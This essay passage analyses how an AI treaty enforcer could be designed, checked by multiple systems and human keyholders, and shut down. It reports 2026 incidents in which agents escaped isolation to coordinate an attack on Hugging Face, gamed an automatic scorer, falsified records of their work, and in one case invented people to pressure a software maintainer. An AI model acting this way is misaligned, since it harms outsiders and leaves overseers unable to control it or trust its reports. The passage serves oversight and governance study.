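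States also try to protect themselves from each other when they design an organisation. Bradford, Gadinis and Linos describe states demanding votes that can block decisions, leadership posts for their own nationals and a place on the agenda for their favourite issues, and call this short-sighted because it leaves the same states dissatisfied with the organisation. In an AI enforcer, American engineers might run the licensing software and Chinese engineers the sensors. Each government would have secured its share, but nobody would be responsible for how the whole system behaved.

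### Strong enough to coerce, strong enough to rule

An enforcer that can coerce every great power can also dominate them. Suppose military strength were a simple quantity, and three powers had 40, 35 and 25 units. An enforcer would need more than 40 units to defeat the strongest power, but fewer than 100 for the three together to be able to overthrow it. If the two strongest might resist together, the enforcer would need more than 75. Only all three together could then remove an enforcer with 80 units, so any one that benefited from its rule could save it by standing aside.

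Disarmament can eliminate the range. If the treaty cuts the members' combined forces from 100 units to 50 and leaves the enforcer with 80, the enforcer is stronger than all of them together. Limits on AI could have the same effect more gradually. The members would stop improving their most advanced systems, while the enforcer would have to keep improving its own to catch new forms of evasion. An enforcer that began with 45 units and grew by 20% a year would pass the members' combined 100 in the fifth year.

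Finnveden and colleagues wrote that a dominant AI institution, to stay in place, would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution of similar strength. They expected this to be cheap for an institution with uncontested economic power. A treaty's members might well want the ban on weapons, but dictatorships also prevent rivals from arising. Members who came to regret creating such an enforcer would be no more able to remove it than cheaters would.

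An enforcer without an army could still threaten to let every chip licence lapse, and this threat would grow as hospitals, banks and armed forces came to rely on AI. The threat would be limited because a determined government could probably break the locks on its chips within weeks or months. Better locks would stop cheaters from escaping punishment this way, but they would also stop innocent states from escaping a runaway enforcer.

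### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, the danger that an AI would pursue something other than its task was mostly theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and tried to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of the evaluator METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, is based on roughly 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages.

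The investigators found that many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs. The agents still tried to get a passing score, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might help the other agents. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

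An enforcer would have similar incentives, because its success would be measured automatically and members might set it tasks it could not complete, such as proving that a country has no hidden data centres. The incident shows that clear instructions and separate computers don't reliably keep agents within their task. The agents were pursuing a score, so it does not show that they were seeking power. A simple program that only compares two satellite images could not have done any of this, because it has no way to act on the world.

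The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates and questions the investigation covered, and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

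The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar experience in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

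These figures are a poor guide to how often an AI would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. An error in the instructions also made some tasks look impossible, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that error. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left for them.

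The agent's reasoning is more worrying for a treaty than its success rate. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent judged the website to be real but still treated the developers on it as part of the test. AISI could not yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. An AI enforcer would have to keep to its limits whether or not it believed a case was real, because treaty members could not be sure what it believed.

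AISI's security staff stopped every run within an hour of noticing the problem, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. An enforcer that could cut off a country's chips might do a lot of damage in that time.

Anthropic found four more incidents in hacking tests built by one of its outside partners. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million other transcripts and found no other case as serious. Such incidents therefore seem rare, but this type of error would matter for an enforcer. Members would want to test it on thousands of simulated crises, and someone could mistakenly connect it to the real licensing office during a drill.

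### Which humans it would obey

Letting an AI enforce a treaty is partly like letting it drive a car and partly like letting it govern a country. Applying a fixed limit on training runs is a task like driving, though much simpler. But a passenger can tell a car to stop, whereas an enforcer is useful only if it keeps working when a government tells it to stop. If the US Congress voted to suspend the treaty, an enforcer that kept American chips within the limit would be overruling a democratic decision, while one that obeyed Congress would mean the treaty did not bind the United States.

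Training an AI to defer to humans is a sensible precaution when one company or government is in charge of it. But officials in Washington and Beijing might give a treaty's enforcer opposite orders, so the treaty would also have to specify which humans the AI must defer to, on which decisions, and how many of them must agree.

### A narrow task and no weapons

The simplest safeguard is to let the AI do very little. The program that decides on penalties might have only two outputs, "renew" and "do not renew", with no internet access and no way to write or run other software. If it went wrong, it could stop chips that should be running or license chips that should not, but it could not attack anyone's computers. The agents that caused trouble in 2026 had far broader tools, which they needed for hacking exercises.

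Investigation is harder to confine, because an AI that searches a company's emails for violations needs to read widely and follow up what it finds. A treaty could have capable agents collect the evidence and a simple program apply the rule. But to get a particular verdict, an agent could falsify the evidence it passes on, much as some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records. The program would then apply the rule correctly to false facts. Inspectors should therefore compare the agents' reports with signed data straight from the sensors.

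A narrow task can also grow through interpretation. Guzman notes that international tribunals' rulings do not formally bind anyone in later cases, which he sees as another way states limit what they give away. Software makes this limit harder to keep, because an AI that had interpreted an unclear rule would probably read it the same way until somebody changed it. One doubtful ruling would become the law in practice. Members could require the system to refer new questions to them, but they would then have to agree on the answers.

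Denying the enforcer weapons prevents the worst outcomes, because staff who exceeded their mandate, a state that captured the system or an AI with its own aims would control only licences. But an unarmed enforcer could do little about a state that had broken its locks, and nothing about a nuclear power willing to fight. Governments would have to decide on any further response, which would bring back the hesitation that automation was supposed to remove.

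### Systems that must agree

Members could also build several systems and require them to agree before a penalty takes effect. Suppose there are three, each of which wrongly fires in 1% of innocent cases and misses 5% of real violations, and their errors are independent. If any two are enough, a wrong penalty requires two or three simultaneous errors:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

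By the same calculation, two or more of the systems miss a real violation about 0.7% of the time. If all three must agree, the chance of a wrong penalty falls to 0.01³, or one in a million. But a single miss then prevents a response, so the three together miss 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of violations. Requiring two out of three to agree therefore produces fewer wrong penalties and fewer missed violations than a single system, while requiring all three reduces wrong penalties further but misses more violations.

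These results hold only if the systems' errors are independent. The systems might share a flaw because their makers trained them on the same mislabelled images, or because all three read the same faulty meter. The last two columns of the table show the results if such flaws cause half of each system's errors and always affect all three at once.

| Rule | Wrong penalties, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | Wrong penalties, half of errors shared | Misses, half of errors shared |
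| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One system | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% | 0.5% | 10% |

With shared flaws, the three systems unanimously impose a wrong penalty in one of every 200 innocent cases, instead of one in a million. An innocent state is then only about twice as safe with three systems as with one. If the flaws caused all the errors, the extra systems would add no protection. Finnveden and colleagues propose a similar vote among many AI systems to keep an institution true to its goals, but only against drift that is effectively random. A vote cannot correct a bias that all the voters share, including one that somebody has hidden in them.

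The three systems should therefore come from different builders, use different data and have no way to communicate. The events at OpenAI show the risk of letting them communicate. Over 90% of the agents on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, and instances of GPT-5.6 Sol worked alongside those of the research model, so two different models from one company were evidently not separate enough. Nobody has yet shown whether models built by rival countries would cooperate in this way.

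The systems might also check less carefully if each relied on the others to catch its mistakes. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people.

A small increase in each system's error rate would weaken the safeguard. If each system wrongly called for a penalty 3% of the time when it expected two others to check its work, the two-of-three rule would produce a wrong penalty in 0.26% of innocent cases, about nine times the original figure. One remedy is to keep each system from learning that the others exist. Another is to assign one of them to look for reasons not to act, and to score it only on that.

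### Who holds the keys

If members do not trust any combination of AI systems, they can also require human approval. In the simplest arrangement, the United States, China and a third party would each hold a cryptographic key, and no penalty could take effect until enough of them had used their keys. This would guard against a faulty AI and capture by any one government. But a keyholder, unlike an AI, has its own country to protect and might withhold approval for that reason.

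Suppose the United States never uses its key in a case against itself, and the other two key holders make the same honest errors as the AI systems.

| Who must approve a penalty on the United States | Real violations that go unpunished | Wrong penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three keyholders | 100% | None |
| Any two of the three | 10% | 0.01% |
| Either of the other two | 0.25% | 2% |

Requiring unanimity restores the veto, because the accused state can stop the penalty by doing nothing, however good the evidence is. The results of a two-of-three rule also depend on China being honest. If the United States and China each always refuse to punish themselves and always agree to punish the other, the third keyholder decides every case alone. Both governments would want to know who that keyholder was, and Khrushchev would have said that no such neutral party exists.

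Requiring both the AI systems and the human keys would make the third keyholder less dangerous, because even a hostile one could not penalise a state unless two AI systems had also found a violation. The keyholders could still excuse a guilty state. With the two-of-three rule at both stages, about 10% of real American violations would go unpenalised, nearly all because the keyholders withheld approval.

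A key protects against a faulty AI only if its holder examines the evidence. If three officials each assume that the other two have read it, they provide no check. The treaty could require one of them, in rotation, to write and sign an assessment before the others vote.

### Switching it off

Members will also want a way to stop the enforcer after it has started. If any member could stop it for good, a guilty state would do so, and if all had to agree, a state that had captured it could keep it running. A sensible treaty would set different rules for a short freeze and a permanent shutdown. For example, any member might be able to freeze new penalties for three days, while a longer halt would require two of three members to agree. A suspect data centre should stay paused during the freeze. Otherwise a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations in those three days, ten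 times what the draft agreement of November 2025 allows for a whole training run.

Someone also has to notice that a freeze is necessary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for a US government project to build AGI, several of which could apply to an enforcer. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and a monitoring team would be separate from the people managing the risks. Staff would have to report worrying behaviour well before it was bad enough to require a halt. One model for urgent reports is CRITIC, an American system for intelligence warnings. In its first year, it cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

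Those rules assume a single government at the top. In a treaty organisation, a Chinese or American technician might call a pause because of a real fault or on orders from home, and colleagues could not always tell which. Pauses by staff should therefore expire quickly unless the member states extend them.

The members could make the enforcer's authority lapse automatically, so that nobody has to shut it down. Its signing key might expire every month unless two of the three keyholders renewed it, much like a short sunset date. But every chip that depends on the enforcer's licences would stop soon after the enforcer did. Members might then tolerate a misbehaving enforcer because switching it off would also shut down the chips in their own hospitals and banks. If the treaty let chips run freely after a shutdown, a cheater could escape the limits by sabotaging the enforcer. A temporary licence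 signed by two governments would reduce both risks, provided that those governments could still agree to sign it during a crisis.

Some features that make an AI institution durable also make it harder to shut down. Copies in many places would protect the enforcer from fires, earthquakes and attacks by a cheater, but members would have to find and stop every copy to shut it down. They could instead keep a few copies at known sites, but then a disaster or an attack might interrupt enforcement.

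Switching a system off also does not remove the cause of its behaviour. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had found agents using an unauthorised message board, and it erased the board on 6 July. It restarted its tests the next day, and within a day of the restart new agents were exchanging messages again. They did not need to remember the old board, because they were similar agents with similar tasks and found a similar opportunity. An enforcer's members should therefore demand more evidence for restarting it than for stopping it. But if a restart needs every member's consent, a state that wants to escape the treaty need only cause one serious malfunction and then refuse consent.
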